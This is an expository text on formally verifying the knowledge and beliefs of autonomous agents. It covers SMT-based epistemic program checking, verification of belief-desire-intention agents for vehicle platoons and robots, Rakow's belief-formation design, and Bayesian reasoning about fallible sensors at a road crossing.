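Gorogiannis, Raimondi and Boureanu (2017), in *A Novel Symbolic Approach to Verifying Epistemic Properties of Programs*, translated questions about knowledge into a form that such a solver can answer. Their method first computes the program's strongest postcondition, a formula that describes exactly the states in which the program can end. For x := y + 5 with no restriction on the starting values, this formula is x = y + 5. To find out whether the first thread knows at the end that y is positive, the solver takes the x that the thread sees and checks whether every y that satisfies the formula is positive. If x is 12, y can only be 7, so the thread knows that y is positive. If x is 3, y can only be −2, so the thread knows that y is not positive.

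They tried the method on the dining cryptographers and on a voting system called ThreeBallot. A ThreeBallot voter receives three identical ballots, ticks a candidate's name on two of them to vote for that candidate, and ticks it on one to vote against. The system publishes all the ballots in random order, and a candidate's total is the number of ticks minus the number of voters. In the researchers' program, a public observer sees only each candidate's total and must not know that voter 1 chose candidate 1. This requires assuming that every candidate received at least one vote, because the totals from a unanimous vote would reveal how everybody voted.

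The method had three gaps that matter for cars and robots. It could not handle nested knowledge, so it could not check whether B knows that A knows the crossing is safe. It could not handle programs that test what an agent knows, such as "if A knows the crossing is safe, go". And it covered only what an agent knows after a program has run, not what the agent knows about the result beforehand.

In *Automatically Verifying Expressive Epistemic Properties of Programs*, Belardinelli, Boureanu and colleagues illustrate the gap between what an agent knows after a program runs and what it knows beforehand about the result. Their example is the one-line program x := y, where both variables are true or false and the agent sees x but not y. Whenever y is true, the agent knows after the run that x is true. Before the run, it never knows that x will be true, because it cannot see y. A car deciding now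 whether to rely on a message it will receive in a second needs a statement about what it knows beforehand.

### Programs that test what an agent knows

A knowledge-based program has steps that depend on tests of what an agent knows, such as "if I know the crossing is clear, go." A computer usually cannot run one directly because the tests are circular. What an agent knows depends on everything that could have happened, which depends on what the program does, which in turn depends on the result of the test.

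Halpern's *A Note on Knowledge-Based Programs and Specifications* gives the example of a program that repeats one instruction forever: if you know that x is 0, add 1 to y. Suppose y starts at 0 and the agent can see y but not x. If x could have started at any value, the agent never knows that x is 0, so y stays at 0. If x can only have started at 0, the agent always knows that x is 0, so y grows at every step. The code is the same in both cases, and x may really be 0 in both, but the program behaves differently because the possible starting values differ. In general, a knowledge-based program may match no consistent system, exactly one, or several.

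One response is to treat the program as a specification. In *Epistemic Model Checking for Knowledge-Based Program Implementation* (2010), an engineer replaces each test on knowledge with an ordinary test on the agent's own variables, then checks whether the resulting program meets the specification. At the crossing, "A knows it is safe" might become "A has received a message".

*Program Semantics and a Verification Technique for Knowledge-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Belardinelli, Boureanu and colleagues, 2022) avoids the circularity by working with programs that have no loops. Each step takes the set of states that the earlier steps have left possible and produces a new set, so a test of what an agent knows refers to a set that is already fixed.

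### The rules for each step

A state gives a value to every variable, and two states are indistinguishable to an agent if they agree on every variable it can observe. K has its usual meaning under this relation. Belardinelli and colleagues write □_P α for "α holds in every state in which program P can end", and K can appear both inside and outside the □. They also write [β]α for "after a truthful public announcement of β, α holds".

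To check □_P α, the method works backwards through the code using weakest preconditions, a technique that Edsger Dijkstra introduced for ordinary programs. The weakest precondition of a step is the least demanding condition on the state before the step that guarantees α after it. For example, if the step is x := y + 5 and the goal is x > 10, the weakest precondition is y > 5. Each of the language's five constructions has its own rule.

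| Construction | Effect on the set of possible states | Weakest precondition for α |
|---|---|---|
| β? (test) | removes the states where β is false | [β]α |
| x := e (assignment) | saves the old value of x in a new variable with the same observers, then sets x to e | for every k, [k = e]α, with k written for x in α |
| new k · P | adds a variable k that may have any value, then runs P | for every k, the precondition of P |
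| P ; Q | runs P, then Q | the precondition of P for (the precondition of Q for α) |
| P ⊔ Q (choice) | runs P or Q, and every agent sees which | the precondition of P and the precondition of Q |

An "if" statement is a choice between two branches, each of which starts with a test. Assignments save old values, so agents have perfect recall. Model checking with perfect recall takes a lot of computation, but perfect recall helps here because adding one variable for each assignment is enough to track what an agent has seen.

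The rule for assignment differs from Dijkstra's, which would substitute e for x in α. In a later manuscript, *An SMT-based Approach to the Verification of Knowledge-Based Programs*, Belardinelli, Boureanu and colleagues (2024) show why substitution fails. Suppose h is a secret that is 0 or 1, A observes x, and the program is x := h. The goal is that A knows h is 0. Substitution leaves this goal unchanged because it does not mention x, so Dijkstra's rule implies that A knows h is 0 afterwards only if A knew it before. But A learns h by observing x after the assignment. The new rule correctly gives the precondition "h is 0".

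Assigning the secret h to x acts as a public announcement that x now equals h. Every agent learns this, but only an agent that can see x learns the secret from it. This assumes that every agent knows the program's text.

The last stage removes K. The method carries along a formula φ that describes the states currently possible, and replaces K_a α with the following statement:

for all values of the variables that a cannot observe, if φ is true then α is true

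The method translates an announcement [β]α as "if β is true, then α is true", adding β to φ while it translates α. The translated formula contains no knowledge operators. Belardinelli and colleagues prove that the original formula holds in every state described by φ exactly when the translated formula does. An SMT solver then searches for a state that satisfies φ but not the translated formula. If there is none, the requirement holds.

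### The crossing as a program

Suppose that a roadside unit at the crossing sends car A a message m. Let c be true if there is a car on the side road, and g if that car will give way. A can see m but not c or g. The unit runs one line of code, in which ¬ means "not" and ∨ means "or":

m := ¬c ∨ g

Going is safe when there is no car or the car will give way, so "safe" is also ¬c ∨ g. Only a car can give way, so φ is "if g then c", which leaves the three familiar possibilities of an empty road, a car that gives way and a car that keeps coming. The requirement is that if m is true after the program has run, A knows that it is safe:

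□_P (m → K_A (¬c ∨ g))

1. The assignment rule replaces m with a new variable k, which A can also see. The requirement becomes: for every k, [k = (¬c ∨ g)] (k → K_A (¬c ∨ g)).
2. The announcement becomes a condition, and k = (¬c ∨ g) joins φ. The requirement is now: for every k, if k = (¬c ∨ g) and k is true, then K_A (¬c ∨ g).
3. K_A becomes a statement about all values of c and g. Writing c′ and g′ for these values, it says: for all c′ and g′, if (g′ → c′) and k = (¬c′ ∨ g′), then ¬c′ ∨ g′.
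4. To break the requirement, the solver needs k to be true, k to equal ¬c′ ∨ g′, and ¬c′ ∨ g′ to be false. No values satisfy all three conditions, so the requirement holds.

The proof works only if A sees the message. If m were hidden from A, step 3 would also cover all values of k, and the solver could choose a false k together with a car that keeps coming.

A real unit cannot observe c directly and relies on a sensor, which may miss a car. Let d be true if the sensor detects a car. Assume that the sensor never reports a car that isn't there, and that a car that will give way signals this to the unit by radio. The code is now m := ¬d ∨ g, and A cannot see d either. Five combinations of c, d and g are possible.

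| Side road | Sensor | Message m | Safe for A to go? | Does A know it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| empty | detects nothing | true | yes | no |
| car will give way | detects it | true | yes | no |
| car will give way | misses it | true | yes | no |
| car keeps coming | detects it | false | no | no |
| car keeps coming | misses it | true | no | no |

The requirement now fails in every row where m is true. The solver may report the first row, where the road is empty and A would not be harmed. A still doesn't know that it is safe, because it gets the same message in the last row. Steps 1 to 3 are the same as before, except that K_A now also covers the values of d. With k true, the values c′ true, g′ false and d′ false fit everything A has seen and make "safe" false.

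An engineer can make the proof succeed by adding "if c then d" to φ, which removes the two rows where the sensor misses a car. But the solver assumes φ without checking it, and nothing in the unit's code supports the addition.

### What the other car knows

Nested knowledge shows what the newer method adds. Suppose the sensor is perfect again and that B, the car on the side road, can see c and g but not m. The engineer wants B to know that A knows it is safe whenever B gives way:

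□_P ((c ∧ g) → K_B K_A (¬c ∨ g))

B never sees the message, but it can work out that m is true because it knows the unit's code and both of the unit's inputs.

Suppose the radio sometimes fails. Let r be a variable, hidden from both cars, that is true if the message gets through. The code becomes m := (¬c ∨ g) ∧ r. When m is true, A still knows it is safe, but the requirement about B fails, as in the earlier crossing models, because B cannot tell whether the message arrived. The 2017 method could not express the requirement about B.

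The rule for choices can make the method overestimate what agents know. Suppose the unit also keeps a private log, set by the code "if ¬c ∨ g then log := 1, else log := 0". Every agent sees which branch the program takes, so A learns whether it is safe even if the radio has failed and the log is hidden. If the engineer writes the same calculation as log := ¬c ∨ g, A learns nothing from it. A real car cannot see which branch a processor in a roadside unit takes, so with the "if" version the method would credit A with knowledge it doesn't have. Belardinelli and colleagues acknowledge in the 2024 manuscript that their language cannot express some complex private communications that dynamic epistemic logic can.

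The method has a related limit in the medicine delivery example. A program for this example could copy the order to the robot, then set the order to a new value that the robot cannot see and that may or may not equal the old one. The method correctly finds that the robot does not know its copy is current. But because every agent knows the program's text, this robot also knows that the order may have changed, and a well-designed one would ask. The robot in the original story never considered a change, and the method cannot represent its false belief that the order was current.

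### Which questions the method suits

Like the model checkers, the method assumes that an agent knows everything its information implies, so its results are most dependable for privacy requirements. Suppose a hospital program chooses a drug from a patient's diagnosis, and a delivery robot sees only the drug. The solver can show that the robot cannot distinguish two diagnoses that lead to the same drug, and that it can learn the diagnosis whenever it carries a drug that treats only one. A proof that the robot cannot learn something also holds if the robot has never seen the code, provided that the engineer has listed everything the robot can observe.

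To get agents to cooperate, an engineer needs to prove that an agent does know something. Here, such proofs also depend on A knowing how the other programs work, which is doubtful when B comes from another manufacturer. The 2024 manuscript states this assumption explicitly and notes that a thread that knows the program can deduce more from the same values than one that does not.

### The experiments

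Belardinelli and colleagues wrote a translator and ran its output through two SMT solvers, Z3 and CVC5, on a laptop. Their main test was the dining cryptographers protocol. Each pair of neighbouring diners shares a coin that only the two of them see. Each diner announces whether an odd number of these three statements are true: her left coin shows heads, her right coin shows heads, and she paid. If an odd number of diners answer yes, one of them paid; otherwise, none did. The whole protocol is a single assignment to one public variable.

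In the hardest formula, if the first cryptographer has not paid, then after the run she either knows that nobody at the table paid or does not know who did. This formula has one knowledge operator per cryptographer, while the easier formulas have only one each. In one easier formula, she knows that the result is true exactly when someone at the table paid. In another, she knows this before the protocol runs, which the 2017 method cannot express. Belardinelli and colleagues reimplemented that method to run both on the same machine. The times below are in seconds, using Z3, with a limit of 600.

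| Cryptographers | Hardest formula, new method | Hardest formula, 2017 method | Knows after the run, new method | Knows after the run, 2017 method | Knows before the run, new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.05 | 4.86 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 50 | 31 | over 600 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| 100 | over 600 | over 600 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| 200 | over 600 | over 600 | 1.27 | 0.71 | 0.30 |

On the hardest formula with ten cryptographers, the new method is about a hundred times faster than the reprogrammed version of the 2017 method. Belardinelli and colleagues say that the reprogrammed version's times differ from the published ones, most of all for this formula, and suggest that the machine or the way they installed the solvers may be responsible. Their sister paper, *Automatically Verifying Expressive Epistemic Properties of Programs*, reports about 0.1 seconds for the 2017 method on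 the same test. The new method is only about twice as fast as that, although the times come from different machines. Speed also depends on the solver. With 200 cryptographers, CVC5 took 41.9 seconds on the formula that took Z3 1.27 seconds.

The sister paper's method for agents without perfect recall took 70 seconds on the hardest formula with ten cryptographers, while the model checker MCMAS took 0.18 seconds. Belardinelli and colleagues call their method a proof of concept and attribute part of the delay to their tool, which listed every case instead of letting the solver reason about "for all" statements.

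The second test was a logic puzzle. Cheryl gives Albert and Bernard ten possible dates for her birthday: 15, 16 and 19 May, 17 and 18 June, 14 and 16 July, and 14, 15 and 17 August. She tells Albert only the month and Bernard only the day. Albert says he doesn't know the date, but knows that Bernard doesn't know it either. Bernard replies that he didn't know at first but does now, and Albert then says he knows too.

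Albert's first remark rules out May and June, because the days 19 and 18 occur only in those months and would have given Bernard the answer. Bernard's reply rules out the 14th, which occurs in both July and August. Albert can then be certain only if his month has one date left, so the birthday is 16 July. The translation represents the month and day as integer variables and each remark as an announcement about knowledge. Translating the puzzle took 0.10 seconds, and then CVC5 found the answer in 0.60 seconds and Z3 in 1.28. It tests nested knowledge, which the 2017 method lacked, but has only ten possible states.

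### The announcement and what the researchers had tested

The University of Surrey announced the work in an April 2023 press release, reproduced in Nanowerk's *New cyber software can verify how much knowledge AI really knows* (2023). The conference version, *Program Semantics and Verification Technique for AI-centred Programs*, had won the best paper award at the 25th International Symposium on Formal Methods. According to the release, the software can verify how much information an AI has taken from an organisation's database, and could identify whether an AI has learned to win at online poker by exploiting a coding fault. The lead author, Solofomampionona Fortunat Rajaona, cited self-driving cars and hospital robots as examples of systems that interact with each other or with people. A colleague at Surrey, Adrian Hilton, linked the research to generative AI and to protecting "the privacy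 and integrity of datasets used in training".

The National reported that the software was designed to verify how accurately and deeply an AI system understands a subject, and that it could find gaps in a system's knowledge and suggest improvements. The method does not do either of these things, and neither claim is in the release as Nanowerk printed it.

The researchers had tested the method on the cryptographers' protocol and the birthday puzzle, but not on a car, robot, database or trained model. The database claim is the closest to what the method can do, which is show whether the output of a known program reveals a hidden value. The claims about generative AI are much further away. What a language model has learned from its training data is spread over its numerical weights, and nobody has a short program text from which a solver could derive it. In principle, an engineer could write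 a trained network without loops as a long series of assignments, but none of these papers tries this, even for a small network.

Rajaona's two examples describe where such questions arise, and the crossing program above shows that the method can express a simplified version of one. A real car's control software runs in a loop, many times a second, but the new method covers only programs without loops, so an engineer would have to write out a fixed number of rounds of the loop. The 2017 paper includes approximations for loops, but Belardinelli and colleagues note that it gives no example of their use.

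The 2024 manuscript adds proofs, a comparison with the earlier methods and a third case, which is a simplified version of the card game Pit. Three players, Anne, Bob and Cath, hold two cards each from a deck of two Wheat, two Flax and two Rye, and nobody starts with a pair. If Anne and Bob swap their left-hand cards face down, Anne always knows Bob's new left-hand card, because it was hers. If they swap face up, Cath always learns one of Bob's cards and sometimes learns that he now has a pair. The solver checked every formula in under 0.2 seconds. This is the published test closest to the poker example, but the players are variables in a short program, and none of them learns a strategy.

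The manuscript also estimates that the work of translation grows exponentially with the size of the formula in the sister paper's method but only linearly in this one. The estimate excludes the solver's work, during which the hardest cryptographers formula runs out of time. For future work, Belardinelli and colleagues propose agents that remember only some of what they have observed, which would suit a car or robot with a limited log.

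## Checking decisions against the system's own beliefs

The proofs about the roadside unit and the medicine delivery worked only once an engineer had ruled out certain events, such as a sensor missing a car or a doctor changing the order at the last moment. On a real street or ward, nobody can list all such events. Some researchers therefore prove only that the machine never chooses an action it believes to be unsafe. They leave the truth of its beliefs to a separate analysis of the sensors and the surroundings.

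Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2013), in *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems*, present this as a change of formula. A conventional safety requirement is □¬bad, where □ means "at every future moment", so nothing bad may ever happen. Their requirement is □ Bel ¬bad, which means that at every moment the agent believes that nothing bad is happening. (Bel stands for "believes". They write it as B, which is the name of a car here.)

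They check decisions against the system's own beliefs for two main reasons. To prove the conventional requirement, a verifier has to model the street and everyone on it, and the people who rely on the proof, or even the modellers, may not be aware of the model's assumptions. The decision program also often replaces a human pilot or operator, so it makes sense to ask whether it would decide as that person would with the same information. The same group has turned some of the rules pilots follow into requirements of this kind. For example, whenever an unmanned aircraft believes that another is approaching head-on, it must believe that it is turning right.

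### A decision program above the controls

The approach needs a machine with layered software. At the bottom, control software handles steering, braking and distance-keeping, using equations that engineers can analyse with established methods. At the top, a rational agent makes the choices a driver would make, such as whether to cross now. This agent is a program written explicitly in terms of beliefs, goals and intentions. In the most common design, belief-desire-intention (BDI), beliefs are the agent's information, which may be incomplete or wrong. Desires are its long-term goals, and intentions are the goals it is currently pursuing.

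A component between the control software and the agent turns measurements into the simple statements that the agent uses. For example, the control software may store the car's position as exact coordinates, while the agent needs only the belief that the car is in its lane.

The programmer writes the agent's behaviour as plans. Each plan has a trigger, a guard that tests the agent's beliefs and goals, and a list of actions. For car A at the crossing, one plan might be "if A's goal is to cross and A believes that B has promised to give way, then go".

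In this approach, an agent believes a statement if it follows from what the agent has stored, using only the inferences its programming language carries out. The robot that never compares its dose with the table of maximum doses therefore does not believe that the dose is too high, although a model checker for knowledge would report that it knows this.

A guard can also test whether a belief is absent, and this can be dangerous. Suppose A's plan were "go if A does not believe that there is a car on the side road". When the van blocks its view, A has no belief about the side road, so it goes. A would satisfy the requirement that it never go while believing the crossing is unsafe, but it would violate the requirement that it go only if it believes the crossing is safe. Dennis and colleagues explain their formula in words as the agent never believing that something bad happens, which is the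 first, weaker requirement, but the formula itself requires a positive belief. An engineer who relies on such a proof has to check which requirement it establishes.

### Running the program with every combination of inputs

Dennis and colleagues use Agent Java PathFinder (AJPF) to check the agent's actual program rather than a model of it. The agent runs on a modified Java virtual machine that can return to an earlier point in a run and try a different branch. The method has four steps.

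1. The engineer works out from the program which statements can reach the agent from its sensors and from messages.
2. Wherever such a statement might arrive, the checker tries both possibilities, that it arrives and that it doesn't.
3. In each state that results, the checker compares the agent's beliefs, goals, intentions and actions with the requirement.
4. If a run violates the requirement, the checker reports that run as a counterexample.

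A crossing agent with three yes-or-no inputs can receive eight combinations each time it reasons, which gives 4,096 possible sequences over four rounds. The checker covers every sequence, including those with contradictory inputs, such as a clear view of an empty side road together with a message from a car on it. A proof therefore holds whatever the sensors report, and the engineer does not need to model the street.

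The disadvantage is that the checker may find failures that could never happen. The engineer can then add an assumption as a separate formula, visible to anyone reading the proof, for example that only a car on the side road sends the message. Conclusions about the world also need explicit assumptions. In one of the group's examples, a robot searches collapsed buildings. If it believes it has found a trapped person, it must eventually believe that the person is free or intend to free them. To conclude that the person really gets out, the engineer has to add assumptions about the robot's sensors and motors.

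Checking also finds ordinary programming mistakes. The group tried to prove that a satellite's agent would always return to its path after a fault. The proof failed because the agent could try to move to two places at once if a message asking the satellite to move elsewhere arrived during the return.

### Joining a platoon

In a platoon, a professional driver leads a line of vehicles that follow automatically at short distances. In *Formal Verification of Autonomous Vehicle Platooning* (2016), Kamali, Dennis and colleagues used the Gwendolen language to write a rational agent for each vehicle, and verified how vehicles join and leave the platoon.

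A vehicle that wants to join in the middle sends a request to the leader. The leader tells the vehicle behind the chosen place to open a gap of about 17 metres, and agrees to the request once the gap is open. The joining driver then changes lane by hand. Automatic speed control brings the vehicle closer to the one ahead, and automatic steering takes over when they are less than 20 metres apart. Finally, the leader has the gap reduced to the normal spacing of about 5 metres.

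The requirements link each action to a belief.

| If the vehicle never believes that... | ...then it never |
|---|---|
| the leader has agreed to its joining | starts to change lane |
| the leader has agreed to its joining | switches on automatic speed control |
| it has changed lane | switches on automatic speed control |
| it is close enough to the vehicle ahead | switches on automatic steering |
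| the leader has authorised it to leave | switches off automatic speed control |

These requirements are simplified. A vehicle that changed lane first and received the leader's agreement afterwards would satisfy the first row. Kamali and colleagues also state the stronger requirement that the vehicle does not start changing lane until it believes the leader has agreed.

AJPF took around 12 hours to check the code of a single agent. It could not check a whole platoon because the number of combinations of beliefs and messages grows too quickly. It also cannot check timing. Kamali and colleagues therefore wrote a second, simpler model of a leader and three followers, which includes timing but leaves out the agents' beliefs. They checked it in under three seconds with Uppaal, a model checker for systems with clocks. Given engineers' estimates of how long each manoeuvre takes, Uppaal confirmed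 that joining takes 50 to 90 seconds and leaving takes 30 to 50.

The two sets of results can provably be combined, because each requirement concerns either timing or one vehicle's beliefs. No requirement mixes the two, as "the vehicle believes that it will finish within five seconds" would. There are also no requirements about one vehicle's beliefs about another's beliefs. AJPF's specification language could not express such a requirement directly, because its belief operator applies only to simple facts.

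The smaller model also helps to check whether an important belief is true. AJPF shows that a vehicle changes lane only if it believes the leader has agreed. Uppaal shows that whenever a vehicle has the leader's agreement, the neighbouring vehicle has already opened the gap. Together, these results give a reason to think there is room when the vehicle moves over, provided the agreement message is genuine and the neighbour reports its spacing accurately.

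The agent that Kamali and colleagues verified is the program that drives the simulated vehicles, and they were also transferring it to a real one. However, they had to leave out two procedures because AJPF could not verify any requirement with them included. One keeps the platoon safe during a temporary communication delay, and the other dissolves it when communication does not recover. The verified code therefore lacks the parts that would handle a lasting loss of messages, which is the problem A and B face at the crossing. Kamali and colleagues also state that their guarantee about the agent's decisions depends on their simplified model of its environment being correct.

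### Looking for a parking space

In *Hybrid Verification Technique for Decision-Making of Self-Driving Vehicles*, Al-Nuaimi, Wibowo and colleagues (2021) used a rational agent to drive a small electric vehicle around a car park in search of a free space. They tested it in simulation and built a real test vehicle. The perception system turns data from nine cameras and a lidar into statements such as "pedestrian detected in the outer zone, in the vehicle's path".

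The outer zone extends 6 metres ahead of the vehicle and 2 metres on the other sides, and the inner zone extends 3 metres ahead and 1 metre on the other sides. The vehicle slows from 5 to 2 miles per hour when a moving object enters the outer zone and stops when one enters the inner zone. If the object is moving fast, the vehicle stops as soon as the object enters the outer zone.

The agent reaches these decisions through a chain of rules. From "car detected in the outer zone, in the vehicle's path" it concludes "may collide", and from that "reduce speed". Before the vehicle drives, Al-Nuaimi and colleagues use MCMAS to check whether the rules are consistent, meaning they never make the same statement both true and false, and stable, meaning the reasoning always settles on an answer after a finite number of steps. MCMAS checked 1,052,670 reachable states in 0.038 seconds.

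MCMAS can check statements about knowledge, but this check doesn't include any. It also doesn't show that the rules are safe. The rule "if a pedestrian is in the inner zone, drive at normal speed" would pass as long as no other rule contradicted it. Al-Nuaimi and colleagues checked the safety of the rules separately, by calculating whether, in the worst case, the vehicle and another moving object could come within a metre of each other.

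While the vehicle is driving, the agent also uses PRISM, a probabilistic model checker. Every 100 milliseconds, the agent updates a model of how each moving object nearby might behave, and PRISM calculates the highest probability that the planned route leads to a collision. In one test, a pedestrian and a car approach side by side. The agent assumes that the pedestrian will at first stop with probability 0.1, keep walking in the same lane with probability 0.6, and move behind the car with probability 0.3. It assumes that the driver will stop with probability 0.1, slow down with probability 0.6, and keep the same speed with probability 0.3.

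| Model | States | Time to check | Highest collision probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 1,238 | 0.036 seconds | 0.252 |
| Car | 659 | 0.019 seconds | 0.003 |

The agent can use these numbers to choose the route most likely to succeed, and the stopping rules still apply if someone comes too close. But the figure of 0.252 is only as accurate as the assumptions about the pedestrian. Al-Nuaimi and colleagues say that the probabilities may not reflect how people behave, and that data from real tests would improve them. Beliefs still need a separate check even when they have probabilities attached.

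The perception system also needs checking. A neural network helps produce the statement "pedestrian detected", and neither MCMAS nor PRISM examines that network. If the network misses a pedestrian, the agent will keep driving while still following its rules.

### The robot with an out-of-date order

The published examples above are about vehicles, spacecraft and rescue robots. *Revisiting Formal Methods for Autonomous Robots* (Azaiez, Anisi and colleagues, 2025), a survey of mathematical verification in robotics, lists nuclear sites, aerospace, agriculture, transport and space as critical uses, but not hospitals. The method would still suit the medicine delivery robot, because its decisions are few and simple.

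Suppose the robot's agent has two plans for the bedside. If it believes that the order is current, it hands over the tray. If it does not believe this, it asks the pharmacy and waits. The requirement is that it never hands over a tray unless it believes that the order is current:

□ (robot hands over tray → Bel order current)

AJPF would try every combination of messages from the pharmacy and confirm that the requirement holds. The requirement also holds in the original story, where the robot delivers the wrong dose. The robot adds the belief "order current" when it collects the tray, and nothing removes that belief, so the robot never uses its second plan.

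An engineer can still see from the proof that the handover depends on this one belief, which the robot acquires in the pharmacy, perhaps long before it reaches the patient. The engineer could change the program so that the robot drops the belief when it reaches the ward and has to ask the pharmacy again. The engineer would then have to prove that the pharmacy's reply is true and stays true until the robot hands over the tray. As the earlier model of the delivery showed, this requires the pharmacy to block changes in the meantime.

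### Designing how a car forms its beliefs

Dennis and colleagues take the agent's incoming beliefs as given. Rakow (2022), in *A Doxastic Characterisation of Autonomous Decisive Systems*, asks how a system should form beliefs from its observations, so that acting on them leads to success. ("Doxastic" means "relating to belief".)

In her example, a self-driving car is trying to turn left across the path of an oncoming car. The road is divided into squares. The self-driving car starts in column 1 and can turn only in column 2. The other car starts in column 4 and is either slow or fast. A slow car moves one square per move, while a fast car moves two squares on its first move and one on each move after that. The cars move at the same time.

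| Other car | Column after one move | If the self-driving car then turns |
|---|---|---|
| slow | 3 | both cars enter the same square and collide |
| fast | 2 | the other car has already moved on to column 1, so the turn is safe |

The self-driving car should turn in front of a fast car and drive straight on if the other car is slow. It cannot see the other car's speed or position, but it can see the other car's colour, and it has a rule that red cars are fast and blue cars are slow. Its colour sensor works only when the cars are less than two squares apart. Otherwise, it reports red cars as blue and blue cars as red.

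The cars start three squares apart, too far for the sensor to work, so the self-driving car begins with a false belief. If the other car is red and fast, the sensor reports blue, and the self-driving car believes that the other car is slow and that turning would be a mistake. The false belief does no harm, because driving one square forward is the right first move in either case. After that move, the cars are close enough for the sensor to work, so the self-driving car corrects its belief and makes the right choice.

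Rakow then supposes that the sensor always swaps the colours and the car always trusts it. An engineer who knew about the fault could program the car to turn whenever it believed the other car to be slow. The car would turn whenever turning was safe and would never collide. But each time it turned, its own beliefs would imply that turning would cause a crash. Rakow does not count this as an autonomous decision, because the car is following the engineer's rule instead of acting on the content of its beliefs. A test that looked only at the car's movements would not distinguish this from an autonomous decision.

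She calls a system autonomous-decisive if it always chooses an action that belongs to a best strategy according to its current beliefs, and if the results are at least as good as those of any strategy based directly on its observations. "Best" refers to a list of goals in order of priority, which in the example puts avoiding a collision above making the turn.

A system can fail the first condition by being too uncertain. If the car considers it possible that it started in either column 1 or column 2, the right action may be to turn in one case and drive on in the other, so it has no single action to choose. Car A at the hidden crossing does not have this problem, because in all three of its possible worlds it can wait a moment and still cross safely later.

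Rakow's main result is that an algorithm can always decide whether some way of forming beliefs makes the system autonomous-decisive. A way of forming beliefs is a function that assigns a belief to each history of observations. The engineer provides a finite model of the world, the goals, the observations that the car can make, and a finite set of beliefs that it can hold. The engineer also provides a knowledge base of rules that the car's beliefs must respect, though these rules may be false. If a suitable function exists, the algorithm constructs both the function and the strategy.

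1. For each possible belief, it finds the actions that belong to a best strategy if that belief is true.
2. In the model of the world, it rules out an action in a given state unless some belief supports that action and respects the knowledge base in that state.
3. It searches for a strategy that uses only the car's observations and does as well as possible with the remaining actions, whatever the other car does.
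4. It assigns to each history of observations a belief that supports the action chosen in step 3.

If the resulting strategy is worse than a strategy that could use every action, no autonomous-decisive system exists for that design. The engineer then has to change the car's sensors, its possible actions or the beliefs it can hold.

For the sensor that always swaps colours, the algorithm could assign the belief "the other car is fast" to the observation "blue". The car would then turn for a good reason. If the engineer requires the car's beliefs to agree with its sensor, the algorithm cannot use this solution and would report that no suitable way of forming beliefs exists.

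Step 4 selects a belief because it supports a successful action, so the belief can be false. Rakow notes that a system does not even have to consider the real situation possible. An engineer who wants true beliefs has to require them separately. The result also covers only the engineer's model of the world, and Rakow leaves the gap between that model and the real world to later stages of design.

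### When the beliefs are false

An agent whose decisions always fit its beliefs can still crash if those beliefs are false. Rakow cites Uber's fatal 2018 crash as one of the accidents that show how far such systems are from meeting high safety standards. Similarly, a proof that a hospital robot acted consistently with its beliefs does not show that it gave a patient the right medicine.

Dennis, Fisher and their colleagues accept that their guarantees cover the system's decisions, not the effects of those decisions, but argue that a proof helps to separate two causes of an accident. The agent may have chosen an action it believed to be dangerous, or it may have chosen reasonably based on false information. If a proof has excluded the first cause, investigators can concentrate on the sensors, the messages and the model of the surroundings. Using a rational agent also makes this easier, because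 its record shows what information it had and what it was trying to achieve.

Engineers can also use the proof to identify in advance which beliefs they have to assure. For the platoon, these include the beliefs that the leader has agreed and that the vehicle ahead is close enough. For the medicine robot, it is the belief that the order is current. The sensors may supply hundreds of other facts, but an error in one of them cannot cause a wrong handover unless it changes a belief that the plan tests. This is an advantage over testing the whole machine at once. The platoon example shows that engineers can sometimes verify the important belief as well.

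This kind of check is weaker where the agent has no relevant belief. If nothing in A's program refers to a child running out from behind the van, AJPF will never try the case where a child appears, and "no child is about to run out" will not be on the list of beliefs to assure. An agent with very few beliefs is also easier to verify, since it has fewer opportunities to believe that something is unsafe. Requiring a positive belief before every risky action, as in the platoon, prevents the simplest version of this problem, but it does not ensure that "safe" in the program covers everything that can make a crossing unsafe.

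A proof that the agent decided correctly also does little to establish who should be held responsible for an accident. The same company may have written the agent, trained the perception system and chosen which statements pass between them, in which case the proof shows which of its departments has to fix the fault.

How much work remains depends on where the beliefs come from. Engineers can check a message from a platoon leader much as they check the agent. To check a belief such as "the side road is clear", they usually have to assess a trained neural network, and they have only begun to apply formal methods to such components. Azaiez and colleagues found 181 relevant papers on autonomous robots from 2007 to 2024. Of these, 130 used model checking, and only 31 applied any formal method to a learned component, although that number has been rising since 2018.

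## Treating knowledge as a degree of belief

Under the definition of K, car A can hardly ever know from a fallible detector alone that the side road is empty. The result is the same whether the detector misses half of all cars or one in a million, and whether the car checks the road once or ten times. A car that moved only when it knew the crossing was safe might never move, whereas a human driver accepts a small risk and crosses.

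For this reason, many engineers want to verify probabilities instead. They think a car should hold a degree of belief, a number between 0 and 1, in each possible state of the road. A verifier can compare these numbers with what happens. If a car estimates a 1% chance of a hidden car on each of 1,000 approaches, about ten of them should have one. The verifier can also measure how often the sensors err and calculate how often the whole system will fail as a result.

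### One clear reading and ten

Suppose that there is a car on the hidden side road on 5% of approaches. A's sensor detects such a car 90% of the time, and it gives a false alarm on 2% of the approaches where the road is empty. Over 100,000 approaches, there are 5,000 hidden cars, and the sensor misses 500 of them. The road is empty on the other 95,000, and the sensor correctly reports this on 93,100. That makes 93,600 clear readings, 500 of them wrong, so one clear reading leaves a probability of about 0.5% that a car is there. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the same result:

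P(car, given a clear reading) = (0.05 × 0.10) / (0.05 × 0.10 + 0.95 × 0.98) ≈ 0.0053

The answer depends on both the sensor and the starting figure of 5%. At a busy crossing where a car is hidden on half of all approaches, the same clear reading would leave a probability of about 9%. Testing only the sensor is therefore not enough to verify the result.

More readings should help, but how much depends on whether the sensor's errors are independent. If each reading has its own 10% chance of missing the car, the chance of ten misses in a row is one in ten billion. But if the van blocks the sensor's view completely, all ten readings will miss the car.

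| How the sensor's errors relate | Probability of a hidden car after ten clear readings |
|---|---|
| Every error is independent | about 6 in a trillion |
| The sensor can never detect 1% of cars, and its other errors are independent | about 1 in 1,550 |
| Every reading repeats the first | about 1 in 187, or 0.5% |

The sensor detects 90% of cars on a single reading in all three rows, so an engineer cannot tell from its average error rate which row applies. Finding out requires repeated readings from the same approach. Even a small correlation makes the calculation badly wrong. In the middle row, where one car in a hundred is undetectable, the risk is a hundred million times higher than under full independence.

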